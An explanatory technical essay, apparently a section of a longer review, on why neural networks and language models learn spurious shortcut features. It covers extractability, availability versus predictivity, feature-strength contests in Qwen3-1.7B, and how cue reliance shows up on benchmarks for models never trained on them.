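In MultiNLI, about 90% of the training examples in which the premise contains all the hypothesis's words are entailments. The other 10% are evidence against the rule that full word overlap means entailment, and BERT's internal representation contains enough grammatical information to distinguish who did what to whom. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a fine-tuned model would still rely on the weaker cue. They hypothesized that reliance depends on how easily the model can extract the spurious and core features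 before fine-tuning, and on how many training examples contain the spurious feature without the core one.

They measure extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels using a classifier. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and, before sending each block, trains the classifier on all earlier ones. A label that the classifier predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a coin-flip guess takes 1 bit and a correct prediction at 99% takes about 0.014 bits. If the classifier learns a feature quickly, most of the feature's labels take few bits and the total is small.

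Lovering and colleagues first tried this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network with no earlier training. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The core feature, which determined the label, varied in difficulty:

| Core feature | Description length, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| The number 1 is present | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176 |
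| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 398 |

The spurious feature, the presence of the number 2, needed only about 400 bits. When the core feature was equally easy, the network learned to ignore the 2 when 0.1% of the training examples had a 2 without the core feature. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept making errors even when such examples were a large part of the training data. The number of shortcut-conflicting examples needed therefore depends on how hard the core feature is to learn, so counting them isn't enough to tell whether a dataset has enough.

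In the next experiments, T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older type of network had to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 20 datasets generated from simple grammars. In one dataset, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was sentence length. Lovering and colleagues report statistically significant correlations that support their hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same bias when reinforcement learning replaced ordinary fine-tuning.

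An auditor using this measure has to know both features and have examples that contain one without the other. The measure is also easy to misuse after fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues found that features whose replacement would usually change the label, such as "not", stay easy to extract from a trained network however weakly they correlate with the label. Finding such a feature in a fine-tuned model is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut, because a sound model would have to use it too.

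### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between a feature's predictivity and its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, which can be measured with counts and odds ratios. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. In the paper's synthetic data, each input is a sum of two features, and multiplying one of them by a larger number makes it more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

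They compared the trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier, which may also use the shortcut to some extent. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, the networks preferred it even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear ones.

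For a simplified two-layer network with a common nonlinear activation function, Hermann and colleagues derive a rule. Let a be a feature's availability and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature if

a(shortcut) · μ(shortcut) > a(core) · μ(core).

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 60% of the time has μ = 0.25. By this rule, a model prefers the 60% feature once it is about five times as available as the 90% feature. A feature that is right 85% of the time needs to be only 1.24 times as available. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, so these ratios are illustrations rather than thresholds for real models.

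Availability also matters in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background predicted it at varying rates. The network relied on the background more than the optimal classifier would. It did better on birds with the wrong background when the researchers made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background. These changes don't affect how often water occurs with waterbirds, so they would leave PMI and z unchanged.

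Murali and colleagues found much the same with prediction depth. Their network used a spurious picture only when it was easier than the core one or about as easy. But availability is hard to measure separately from a shortcut's correlation with the label in a real dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) computed availability from trained networks and found that it rose with that correlation. The measure also missed a shortcut in Waterbirds that the network learned late, because the network had picked up another shortcut first.

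### Contests between perfectly correlated features

When two features always occur together, no statistic computed from the labels can distinguish them, because they have the same PMI, odds ratio and z. An experiment from August 2026 tested which of two such features a language model relies on. In one training set, every passage in class X was Spanish code and every passage in class Y was English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the trained classifier assigned classes by language rather than by type of text.

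The experiment covered 37 features, including all capitals, emotional tone, negation and lying, and these formed 663 workable pairs. Each pair can occur in two ways, such as Spanish code against English prose or English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. The researchers either fine-tuned the whole model or trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

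They gave each feature a strength s, much like a chess rating, and chose the strengths so that

average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B ≈ s(A) − s(B).

If A has a strength of 9 and B a strength of 6, the classifier should favour A with log-odds of 3, or a probability of about 95%. To check the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted which of the missing pair the classifier would favour. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

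Probing and fine-tuning produced rankings of feature strength with a correlation of only 0.63, so a probe is an unreliable guide to what a fine-tuned model will use. The language of the text and substitutions such as "4" for "a" were among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies could therefore learn to detect almost any other feature that correlates with lying in its training data instead.

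The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. AI agents ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author's biggest concern is that the data consist mostly of passages written by a language model. When two features were about equally strong, the model used neither in around 40% of the fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every passage the same label. The rankings were also less reliable with six correlated features than with two, and real datasets often have many correlated features.

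### Models that never trained on the benchmark

Most of these experiments used models trained on labels containing the cue, and such models can learn even an arbitrary quirk of one dataset. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) trained models on several datasets, removed one dataset, and trained again. The change in the models' associations between keywords and labels matched the removed dataset better than any other. They read these associations from the models' internal numbers and did not intervene on the keywords, so the result shows that the models stored the associations but not that they relied on them.

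Developers now mostly use benchmarks to test general models that have not trained on the benchmark's labels. Such a model benefits from a cue only if it already has a habit that points the same way. Suppose each question has two answers, and the longer one is correct in a share q of them. When the model doesn't know the answer, it picks the longer one with probability h. If this habit is unrelated to which answer is correct, the model's accuracy on those questions is

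qh + (1 − q)(1 − h) = ½ + 2(q − ½)(h − ½).

With q = 0.8, a model that picks the longer answer 70% of the time scores 62%, one that picks it 30% of the time scores 38%, and one with no preference scores 50%. Data-only detectors measure q, but finding h requires testing the model on questions where length is unrelated to the correct answer, or on rewritten answers like the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues used for flattery and jargon.

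Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena data, in which refusals usually lose. The model did far worse than chance on the Safety part of RewardBench 2, where refusals usually win. Refusal, a cue that would have helped a model trained on the benchmark, therefore lowered this model's score.

On HaluEval, ChatGPT seems to have had little or no tendency to judge answers false because they were long. If that tendency had been strong, ChatGPT should have scored much higher than it did, because length is enough to identify most of the false answers.

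General models are more likely to rely on regularities in the world or in ordinary text than on one dataset's quirks. For example, Llama 3.2 tends to report non-existent fire hydrants in street scenes. The relative plausibility of the endings probably also helps models answer HellaSwag questions without the passage.

Examples in the prompt are an intermediate case, because the model sees some labels but its parameters do not change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* cites earlier findings that GPT-3 tends to read ambiguous examples as about sentiment rather than topic, and that large language models pick up spurious correlations from prompts. The August 2026 experiment also put correlated examples in the prompt for 32 pairs of features. The resulting ranking again correlated at about 0.63 with the one from fine-tuning, but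 the margins were about a sixth as large. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that the idea of extractability is hard to apply to examples in a prompt.

The line between trained and untrained models is also not always clear, because SNLI and MultiNLI have been public for years and a general model may have seen their examples, labels included, during its original training. A high score on questions where the cue points to the right answer could then come from memory, the cue or skill. Newly written questions where the cue points to the wrong answer can better separate these explanations, provided they are otherwise about as hard as the originals.
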